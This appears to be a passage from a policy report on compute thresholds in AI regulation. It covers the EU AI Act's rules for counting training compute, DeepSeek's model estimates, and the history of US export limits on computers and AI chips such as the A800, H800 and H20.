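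The exclusion has a practical justification. Erben and colleagues point out that it is extremely difficult to work out how much of one model's training compute contributes to another's abilities. A developer that queries a rival's closed model also usually won't know how much compute was used to train it. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate in such cases. A developer that trained the parent model itself doesn't need to estimate, so the Commission could have limited the exclusion to other companies' models.

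The developer may have separate duties for the parent model, for instance if it sells access to that model. It is less clear whether they apply if the developer keeps the model in-house. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, but it is debatable whether generating training data is such a process.

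| Compute spent on | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Count | Leave out if reusable, though they note that the Act's recitals list it |
| Abandoned training branches | Leave out | Count | Leave out |
| Training a parent model | Leave out | Count, unless it is a free public model | Leave out if the parent is frozen |
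| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Count | Leave out, with a justification | Count |

Casper and colleagues favor exempting safety training from the compute total so that a developer near the threshold does not skimp on it. Erben and colleagues reply that safety training often improves capabilities as well, so an exemption would make the total less meaningful. Safety training currently tends to use little compute compared with pre-training, so the simpler rule of counting it seems preferable.

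### Estimating the total

Providers may choose how to estimate their compute. The hardware method is

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

In one example, the Commission estimates that 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s at 50 percent utilisation amount to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Providers can instead count operations from the model's design, usually with the 6ND formula for large dense language models, which use every parameter on every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, the provider counts the operations performed in each training pass, which leaves out the inactive parameters. All operations count equally, whatever the number format.

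The estimate must, in the provider's best judgement, be accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that estimates 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25. Actual compute could exceed the threshold for any estimate above about 0.77 × 10^25, but the Commission asks for notification only if the estimate itself meets the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use.

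The choice of estimation method can matter more than the 30 percent error margin. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models, which differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If one method gave 0.85 × 10^25 and the other 1.19 × 10^25, a provider that calculated only the lower figure would not notify. A provider that calculated both could hardly claim that the lower was accurate to within 30 percent, but the guidelines do not require both. Erben and colleagues would require providers to report both and would apply the threshold to their geometric mean, which here is 1.01 × 10^25. This would make it harder to choose a method for its result, but would add some paperwork for companies that already track their computing closely.

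A provider must first estimate its training compute before the large pre-training run begins, because it has to reserve chips in advance and can therefore predict the total. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period starts then. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know this one to three weeks before the run. They say a notification at this stage has limited value for assessing risk because there is no trained model to examine, and they recommend further reports after training.

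If the prediction is below the threshold, the provider must track its actual and expected compute use throughout the model's "lifecycle", which the Commission defines to include all later development by the provider or on its behalf, even after release. BIS left open in its proposal whether pre-training and later reinforcement learning count toward the same total. Under the Commission's definition they do, even if the provider hires a contractor for the second stage.

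### When another company changes the model

The lifecycle rule covers only the company's own work. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

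If a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that fine-tunes it with more than 10^25 FLOP becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities because the original did. The company must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, but its documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification.

If the company does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the line becomes one third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. In this example, that makes the rule three times as strict, so the company has a reason to ask the original provider for the figure.

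Now suppose that one company makes three successive changes, each using 30 percent of the original compute.

| Change | Compute of this change | All changes so far | Share of the original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 30% |
| Second | 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 60% |
| Third | 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 90% |

None of the three changes reaches one third on its own, but the first two together exceed it. The guidelines contain no rule for adding changes together. They refer to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular, and the passage that joins successive stages into one lifecycle expressly excludes changes by another company. The Commission could still argue that the three changes are one modification, or that together they alter the model significantly, since one third is only an indicator. But a company that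 wanted to split its work could reasonably argue that the text counts each change separately.

The problem is worse when three different companies modify the model in turn. The second receives a model already trained with 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP and could claim that this model is now the "original", which would raise its threshold to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If each company used just under one third of the compute that had gone into the model it received, the total would reach about 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP after three rounds, more than double the starting amount, without any of them becoming a new provider.

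A similar gap exists at the 10^25 threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is not presumed to pose systemic risk. A second company then trains it further with 0.25 × 10^25 FLOP, or 28 percent of the original compute. The total is now 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, but on the compute indicator alone neither company has to notify, because the first did not do the extra training and the second added less than one third of the original compute.

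A rule that added up the compute used for all changes since the last version with its own provider could close both gaps. Each company would have to pass its compute figure on to the next, a modest burden for firms spending millions of dollars on training. The Commission says few modifications currently reach one third and calls the criterion forward-looking, so it has had little practical reason to settle the point yet.

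The one-third figure is open to question. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant gain of about 2 percent in a language model's pre-training performance once it reaches 14.4 percent of the initial compute. They recommended that the United States count fine-tuning above 15 percent toward its threshold. Their recommendation was about what to count rather than who becomes a provider, and a 2 percent gain is small, but the result suggests that some changes well below one third have measurable effects.

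### Models above the threshold and just below it

Pistillo and Villalobos report around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP, based on Epoch AI's list as of 30 December 2024. The number must have grown in the nearly two years since. Erben and colleagues forecast the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, but their range of 25 to 2,007 models is too wide to be much use for planning.

There is no published evidence that developers cluster just below 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a legal scholar's warning that the threshold encourages providers to optimise their models to fall under it, but that is a prediction about incentives. Clustering would also be hard to detect, because most developers do not publish their compute and outside estimates can be off by a factor of two. Estimates that rough could not reveal a gap as narrow as the one in the invented example of firms trimming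 their runs.

Only providers that meet the threshold have to notify the Commission, so it would have to ask the others for information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical documentation that providers must supply on request includes the computational resources they used, so officials could use it to identify models between 10^24 and 10^25. They would miss some, because providers of free open-source models below the threshold are exempt from keeping that documentation.

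Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technological developments make this necessary, but sets no timetable. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They argue that 10^25 now captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that officials should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half. They therefore also propose tying the threshold to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run.

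Better training methods, by contrast, are a reason to lower a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of ability. Erben and colleagues recognise this, but they advise raising the number because they choose to track the frontier instead. The Act supports that choice, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But raising the threshold to 10^26 would end automatic notification for every model between 10^25 and 10^26, including any that turned out to be unusually capable. The Commission can already release older models one at a time through the rebuttal procedure, which is a more careful way to narrow the class as long as the number of cases is manageable. *Beyond Training* still listed the threshold at 10^25 in September 2026.

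### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission could decide which models posed systemic risk but could not penalize providers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, far more than US state laws allow.

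By early October 2026, no fine, recall or compulsory evaluation under these powers appears to have become public. Two months is a short time for a formal case, and the European Commission had promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" that relies heavily on informal contact with providers. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence about whether companies are complying.

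To find providers that understate their compute, Erben and colleagues recommend comparing hardware and parameter estimates, investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared totals, and providing protected channels for whistleblowers. Undeclared runs are harder to find. For these, they suggest keeping a database of large computing clusters and their owners, and requiring cloud companies to identify customers that use large amounts of compute. They consider it unclear whether the Act currently gives the Commission the legal authority to obtain cloud companies' data.

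## DeepSeek's models and the limits of counting training compute

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time. By the standard estimate, training V3 took a third of the compute at which the European Union presumes systemic risk and a thirtieth of the American threshold, so DeepSeek did not need to split the run or misreport it to stay below either threshold.

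### Checking the figures for V3 and R1

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its pre-training data at 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reports 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Dividing the number of operations by the GPU-seconds gives about 340 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, an ordinary speed equal to 35 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which implies almost the same speed per GPU, and rates its performance as comparable to V3's or worse. DeepSeek therefore saved compute mainly by doing fewer operations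 per token, since V3 has about a tenth as many active parameters as Llama.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) ran a similar check. Its formulas predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours, against the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for all stages of training. The figures are consistent with each other, but both checks start from the design DeepSeek published. Anyone can count the parameters in the released weights, but the token count is harder to verify. A company that understated its tokens and its GPU-hours in the same proportion would pass both checks.

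DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The company said this excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data, which can account for the larger part of the total. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. The exclusion matters greatly for estimating what such a model costs to build, but it has little effect on the legal count because the European Commission also leaves out exploratory research. At V3's rate, reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take 8.1 million GPU-hours, so DeepSeek would have had to conceal 5.3 million hours of countable training, nearly twice what it declared, for V3 to qualify.

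R1 added little to the total. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model to make an experimental version, R1-Zero, which took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips, and preparing data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. These steps add up to about 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5 percent of V3's total. Including them brings R1's cumulative compute to only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

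### The 2026 models

DeepSeek released preview versions of two models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the parameter and token counts needed to estimate their pre-training compute.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 33% |
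| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 380% |

V4-Flash is the clearest example of rising efficiency. Its pre-training took about a quarter less compute than V3's, but in DeepSeek's own tests its base model scored higher than V3.2's on 17 of 24. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* describes V3.2 as still built on the V3 design. Flash did worse on some tests of coding and mathematics.

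V4-Pro is too close to the threshold for the 6ND formula to determine whether it is above or below. If post-training added 5 percent, as it did for R1, the total would be about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula also leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text, and DeepSeek trained the model on sequences of up to a million tokens. But some of the post-training may not count. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them as teachers for the final model. If the Commission treats the specialists as parent models, it would exclude the compute that trained them. DeepSeek's (2026) model card for V4 gives no compute figure.

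### How ability rises faster than the count

A mixture-of-experts model saves compute by leaving most of its parameters idle. In each layer of V4-Pro, a routing step sends every token to 6 of 384 specialised blocks, called experts, and one further expert handles all tokens. The model can store what it learns in 1.6 trillion parameters but computes with only 49 billion of them for each token. Pistillo and Villalobos propose remedies for several other gaps in the count, but none for sparse designs like this one. A regulator could count all the parameters, which would put V3 at 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but most of those operations never took place, and the rule would penalise every small developer that chose a sparse model because it was cheaper.

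Reinforcement learning after pre-training can produce a large gain for little compute. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones, without showing it how to reason. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The reinforcement learning took less than 4 percent of the GPU-hours used to train V3.

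Pistillo and Villalobos propose a 15 percent threshold for fine-tuning that would apply to all stages added together. They want to spare ordinary developers, and the rule does that well. When they wrote, more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama were available on one website, and 15 percent of a 10^26-operation run would cost over $15 million. But all of R1's post-training would have fallen below the threshold. The percentage is based on gains in general text prediction, and a model can improve greatly at mathematics with less compute than that. They acknowledge in a footnote that some methods achieve large gains with 1 percent or less.

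DeepSeek also relied on *distillation*. It used R1-series models to improve V3's reasoning and released several small models distilled from R1. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators could cover every distilled model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Alternatively, they suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 FLOP in Europe.

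The first remedy would not have covered V3, because its teacher was below the threshold too, but it would impose the full duties on a university group that fine-tuned a tiny model on a few thousand answers from a very large one. The second would have covered V3 and probably both V4 models, but not the university group. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024, though the number will have grown. The tenfold figure is also a high estimate, because it rests partly on students that are about a tenth of their teacher's size, which is different from matching the teacher with a tenth of the compute. In the direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute than models trained without a teacher.

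Developers can also *reuse or enlarge an existing model*. To enlarge one, they add untrained parameters to a trained model, so the larger model starts out partly trained. Pistillo and Villalobos found savings of 20 to 76 percent in earlier experiments. They would lower the European threshold for enlarged models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP or, more cautiously, 2 × 10^24. For other forms of reuse, such as starting a new model from an agent trained earlier, they propose the same tenfold reduction as for distillation. Few small developers train at that scale, but those that do would have to document where every part of a model came from, and would face a lower threshold because they had used compute more efficiently.

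Finally, a developer or user can spend more compute at inference. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens as it checked its work and tried other approaches. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised its competition score from 77.9 to 86.7 percent with no additional training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute per request can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. They propose converting the excess inference compute into equivalent training compute and adding it to the total, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run at 1,000 times the usual level would count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

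This remedy would be hard to apply to DeepSeek. V4's users can choose among three reasoning settings, so the same weights could be above or below the threshold depending on the setting. A developer that releases its weights cannot control how others run them. Regulators would also have to watch hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP, many of them from small firms. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that the problem may be smaller than it looks, because heavy inference makes every answer more expensive, which discourages firms from using it to escape a rule. The expense would not discourage someone who needed only a few very good answers.

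All the adjusted thresholds require a regulator to know which techniques a developer used. DeepSeek also used distillation, reinforcement learning and long reasoning on the same models, so multiplying the estimated savings would count some gains twice. For a model in V4-Pro's position, direct testing would be more reliable than another correction to the FLOP count.

### What is known about other firms' outputs

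DeepSeek openly distils its own models, but it is disputed whether it also trained on rivals' outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid, but it did not publish that evidence. DeepSeek's researchers later said they had not intentionally included OpenAI-generated data in V3's pre-training, though some of the web pages they collected contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

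The V4 model card neither mentions training on other companies' outputs nor rules it out. DeepSeek states that it pre-trained V4 on public and licensed data, and it enters "N/A" under model dependencies. It also states that its research team produced the question-and-answer pairs for later training "manually or automatically", and "automatically" could cover text from any model.

Training on a rival model's outputs would add little to V3's compute count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer obtained a billion tokens from a rival's model with 200 billion active parameters. Generating them would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 0.01 percent of V3's pre-training compute. The European total would still exclude the rival's much larger training compute. Proof of large-scale copying would nevertheless change what can be concluded about efficiency from V3, because its low cost would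 then depend partly on another company having already paid for an expensive model.

### Whether training compute still works as a filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticises the use of training compute as a first filter, which Heim and Koessler support. According to *Beyond Training*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that much of a model's ability comes from how people use it after training.

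Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B supports Hooker on this point. The European threshold covers Llama, which used more than eleven times as much compute, but not V3, which performed at least as well. Heim and Koessler can answer that it is acceptable for a filter to catch too many models, since officials can examine Llama and release it from the extra duties. That answer does not apply to V3, because officials do not examine models that the filter misses.

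How much a missed model matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the leading models by three to six months in reasoning. Officials who mainly want early notice of new dangers can get it from the leading models, which are more likely to be above the threshold. But three to six months is a very short lead if the goal is to supervise a particular ability wherever it appears.

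Falling compute requirements make the second aim harder. Barnett cites estimates that range from a threefold to a sixtyfold fall each year. At the threefold rate, a developer could match V4-Pro's pre-training with 10^24 FLOP in about two years. At the sixtyfold rate, it would take less than seven months. A regulator cannot plan a fixed threshold around a range that wide, and would have to test models below the threshold regularly to find out how fast it was becoming less effective as a filter.

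OpenAI's GPT-5 shows that training compute can fall even at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less compute in its final training than its predecessor, despite outperforming it on many useful tasks. Each earlier full generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern.

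Epoch AI's explanation is that new reasoning techniques had made post-training unusually productive. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new techniques, they could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gives the same performance as $200 million and $2 million did before. OpenAI had little time to apply these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, because it faced competitive pressure and larger models take longer to experiment on.

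These are outside estimates, since OpenAI's exact figures are uncertain, and they do not show that GPT-5 fell below any legal threshold. But they weaken the case for Erben and colleagues' proposal to set the European threshold at a tenth of the largest known run. In Epoch AI's illustration, one model matches another with 11 percent as much training compute, so it would only just be covered.

Heim and Koessler's position holds up better over a longer period. Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary, because post-training was growing fast enough to become a large part of the total within about a year. It also thought that OpenAI had probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments were included. Projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A company's total compute may therefore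 be a steadier sign of which companies are at the frontier than the size of any single run. To measure it, officials would have to count the compute used in experiments, which the present rules leave out.

On this evidence, training compute is still worth collecting, because it is the only measure officials can put a number on before a model exists. But low training compute is a poor reason to leave a model unexamined. Hooker's criticism applies most strongly to rules that rely on the threshold alone, and the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold partly answers it.

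### Telling efficiency from avoidance

DeepSeek had strong reasons to save compute that had nothing to do with reporting rules. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes its chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek had already tested V3's main design features in its previous model, V2, and they make the model cheaper to run as well as to train. Training V3 took a third of the compute set as the European threshold, so a company concerned only with staying below the threshold could have used three times as much.

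V4-Pro's 97 percent looks more suspicious, because an official would expect a figure like that if a firm had trimmed its run. But the amount of available data is a simpler explanation for the run's length, since DeepSeek trained Flash, which was nowhere near the threshold, on almost the same number of tokens. A company trying to stay below 10^25 FLOP would also have been wise to leave more than 3 percent for post-training. DeepSeek could still have chosen the model's size with the threshold in mind, and nothing it has published rules that out.

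Internal records would be better evidence. Planning documents might show that a developer reduced a model's size or token count after receiving legal advice. Training logs would show when the developer began the final reduction in learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), and officials could compare that date with the original plan. V4's published schedule holds the rate steady for most of the run and lowers it near the end, so the schedule alone does not show when DeepSeek decided to stop.

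Officials could also ask whether a developer's choice would have made sense without the rule. Using a sparse model makes sense if it halves the electricity bill. A choice is harder to explain if the developer spent extra money to move work into an uncounted category, for example by training a large teacher that it never used or sold and then distilling it into a model just below the threshold. The developer might still have an innocent reason, such as making a product cheap enough to serve to millions of people. The Commission does not need to prove a motive before it designates a model, so it can act on the model's capabilities and consider intent only where a developer has given false figures.

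## Performance limits on exported computers and AI chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just under the American export limits then in force. Those limits apply to the speed of hardware, so an official can check them before a buyer trains anything. The United States has limited computer exports since the Cold War. Earlier rules rated whole computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and officials had to raise the limit repeatedly because ordinary products kept exceeding it.

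### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the limit from 1992, when the Commerce Department required a licence for any export above 195 MTOPS. From 1996, the limit depended on the destination. The table gives the later figures for a middle group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

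| Date | A licence was needed above | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Exports generally |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS (military buyers), 7,000 (civilian) | China, Russia and others |
| February 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS (military), 12,300 (civilian) | China, Russia and others |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | China, Russia and others |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | China, Russia and others |
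| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | China, Russia and others |

The limit for civilian buyers in this group rose 27-fold in six years. Microprocessors were improving so quickly that office computers soon exceeded each new limit. In July 1999, BXA, as BIS was then called, published a briefing in which an official predicted that a mail-order laptop costing a few thousand dollars would exceed 2,000 MTOPS by that autumn. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit.

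Industry also influenced the numbers. According to The New York Times (1999), computer companies proposed the 12,300 MTOPS limit because they feared losing billions of dollars in Chinese sales. The 2002 limit reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. A popular server with 32 Itaniums rated 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, notes that the official justification for this increase focused on how available such computers were. Availability is a good reason to give up an unenforceable limit, but officials can't judge from it what a foreign military could do with the machines.

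### The Power Mac G4

Apple released the Power Mac G4 on 31 August 1999. TechJunkie rates the 450 MHz model at 2,775 MTOPS, which put a desktop computer for designers and home users above the 2,000 MTOPS threshold. Apple made this a selling point, and Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* quotes an advertisement claiming that the American government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time.

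McLoughlin and Fergusson describe milder export rules than a Pentagon ban on sales in 50 countries, a story repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*. A military buyer in China needed a licence for a 2,775 MTOPS computer, but a civilian buyer did not, because the civilian limit was 7,000 MTOPS. For a civilian sale, Apple had to notify the Commerce Department and could ship the computer if no agency objected within ten days.

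President Clinton had already announced higher limits in July. The Arms Control Association reported that they would take effect in February 2000 unless Congress rejected them, so the G4 was above the limit for only about five months. The delay came from a 1997 law that required the President to justify a higher notification level in a report and then wait six months. A limit that takes six months to change will often be out of date when the industry's products double in speed every year or two.

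The distinction between civilian and military buyers was also hard to enforce, since a fast computer sold to a Chinese company could end up with the army. The government dropped the distinction in 2000.

### Clusters and the limits of control

Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines by connecting several. Suppose a laboratory in 1999 bought 20 computers rated at 1,900 MTOPS each. None needed a licence or advance notice, but their combined rating was 38,000 MTOPS, more than five times the civilian limit. The cluster would be slower than a single 38,000 MTOPS machine on problems that required constant communication between processors, but it would work well on problems that could be split into independent parts.

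A House of Representatives committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were doing this. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the system was ineffective because it focused on individual machines and could not prevent clustering. GAO considered restricting network equipment instead, but industry representatives thought only some high-end products could be controlled. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but he kept them only because the law required it.

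*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study that helped to shape the 1996 limits, set out three premises that must hold for any limit to work. Some important military problems must require high-performance computers, some hostile countries must have the skill to work on those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible. There is no reason for a limit if either of the first two premises fails, and no way to enforce one if the third fails.

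The test gives a range for the limit. The lower bound is the speed below which governments cannot keep computers from spreading. It depends on what hostile countries can build themselves, and on how small the machines are, how easily owners can expand them, and how many manufacturers, dealers and unit sales there are. Governments can control a room-sized supercomputer that one company installs for a few dozen customers, but not an equally fast small server that thousands of dealers sell. The upper bound is the speed required by the least demanding military applications that need more than the lower bound.

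In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a group of military research applications starting at about 7,000 and a group of operational uses, including military weather forecasting, starting at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore made sense at the time. But they expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000, by which time computers whose export could not be controlled would be able to run applications in both groups.

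GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls* criticised the study for lacking evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. The objection is fair for the particular numbers, but the industry's later history supports the general forecast. The study's most useful advice was to recalculate both bounds at least once a year. Governments had tended to postpone reviews until industry pressure forced one.

### A new formula in 2006

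The Bureau of Industry and Security stopped measuring computer performance in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 2006. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula treated clusters of cheap processors as equivalent to specialised supercomputers. The formula also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary chips had begun to perform in bulk for video and sound. Counting these operations could overstate a computer's scientific ability by a factor of two.

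The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counted only floating-point operations per second on numbers of at least 64 bits. The formula multiplied this rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. An ordinary cluster reached it at 2.5 trillion unweighted operations per second, and a vector machine at 0.83 trillion. BIS acknowledged that it had set the limit partly in response to the clusters China had already built from commercial parts.

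This was a better measure for nuclear simulations and aircraft design. But BIS had stopped counting operations on shorter numbers, which later became the main work of AI training, done mostly with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. When the government restricted exports of AI chips in 2022, it needed a formula that counted those operations again.

### October 2022 and the A800 and H800

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it both scored at least 4,800 on a measure similar to TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The second condition addressed the clustering problem, since a chip with slow connections should be less useful for large training runs, however fast its arithmetic.

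But a chip had to meet both conditions to be restricted, so Nvidia only had to make its chips fail one. The A100 exchanged data at exactly 600 GB/s. Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic speed but ran its connections at 400 GB/s. It then made the H800 by slowing the H100's connections from 900 to 400 GB/s. Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* describes the A800 as having "a fraction of the power" of the A100, which is misleading, since only the connections were slower. Intel also released a reduced version of its Gaudi 2 chip for China.

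The slower connections seem to have been only a small handicap for DeepSeek. Its H800s had less than half the connection speed of Meta's H100s but did at least 79 percent as much useful work per second, though the comparison is rough because the two companies trained very different models. DeepSeek's engineers had to write software that sent less data between chips, which took substantial work but only had to be done once.

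The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in its January 2025 rule that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 definition with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It closed this gap in October 2023, a year after the first rule. The National Security Data and Policy Institute (2025) reports that DeepSeek had bought a substantial but unknown number of H800s by then. The change prevented further lawful sales but did not affect chips already in China.

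### October 2023 and the H20

The 2023 rule dropped the connection speed and made a TPP of 4,800 enough on its own to require a licence. It also added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. This was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If its maker cuts the design into three, each piece has a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 267 square millimetres, so its density is still 6 and it needs a licence. Four pieces with a TPP of 1,200 each would escape the rule, but a buyer would have to connect many more of them.

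Chips somewhat below these levels fell into a second band with a lighter notification procedure. This band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) said the agency had also tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade". This is one reason the density test covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, warned that distinguishing these from consumer chips is a partly intractable problem, because both can do the same arithmetic.

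Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Nvidia based it on the H100 and disabled much of the arithmetic circuitry. Because the chip kept its full area of about 814 square millimetres, its performance density is only 2.9. The H20 therefore fell outside both bands.

| Chip | Limit it had to satisfy | How Nvidia satisfied it | Ability it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
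| A800 | October 2022: connections below 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | The A100's arithmetic speed (TPP 4,992) |
| H800 | October 2022: connections below 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | The H100's arithmetic speed (TPP about 15,800) |
| H20 | October 2023: TPP below 2,400 and density below 3.2 | TPP 2,368, density 2.9 | Memory speed of 4,000 GB/s and connections of 900 GB/s |
| H200 | None; Nvidia designed it for general sale | No change | TPP about 15,800 and memory speed of 4,800 GB/s |

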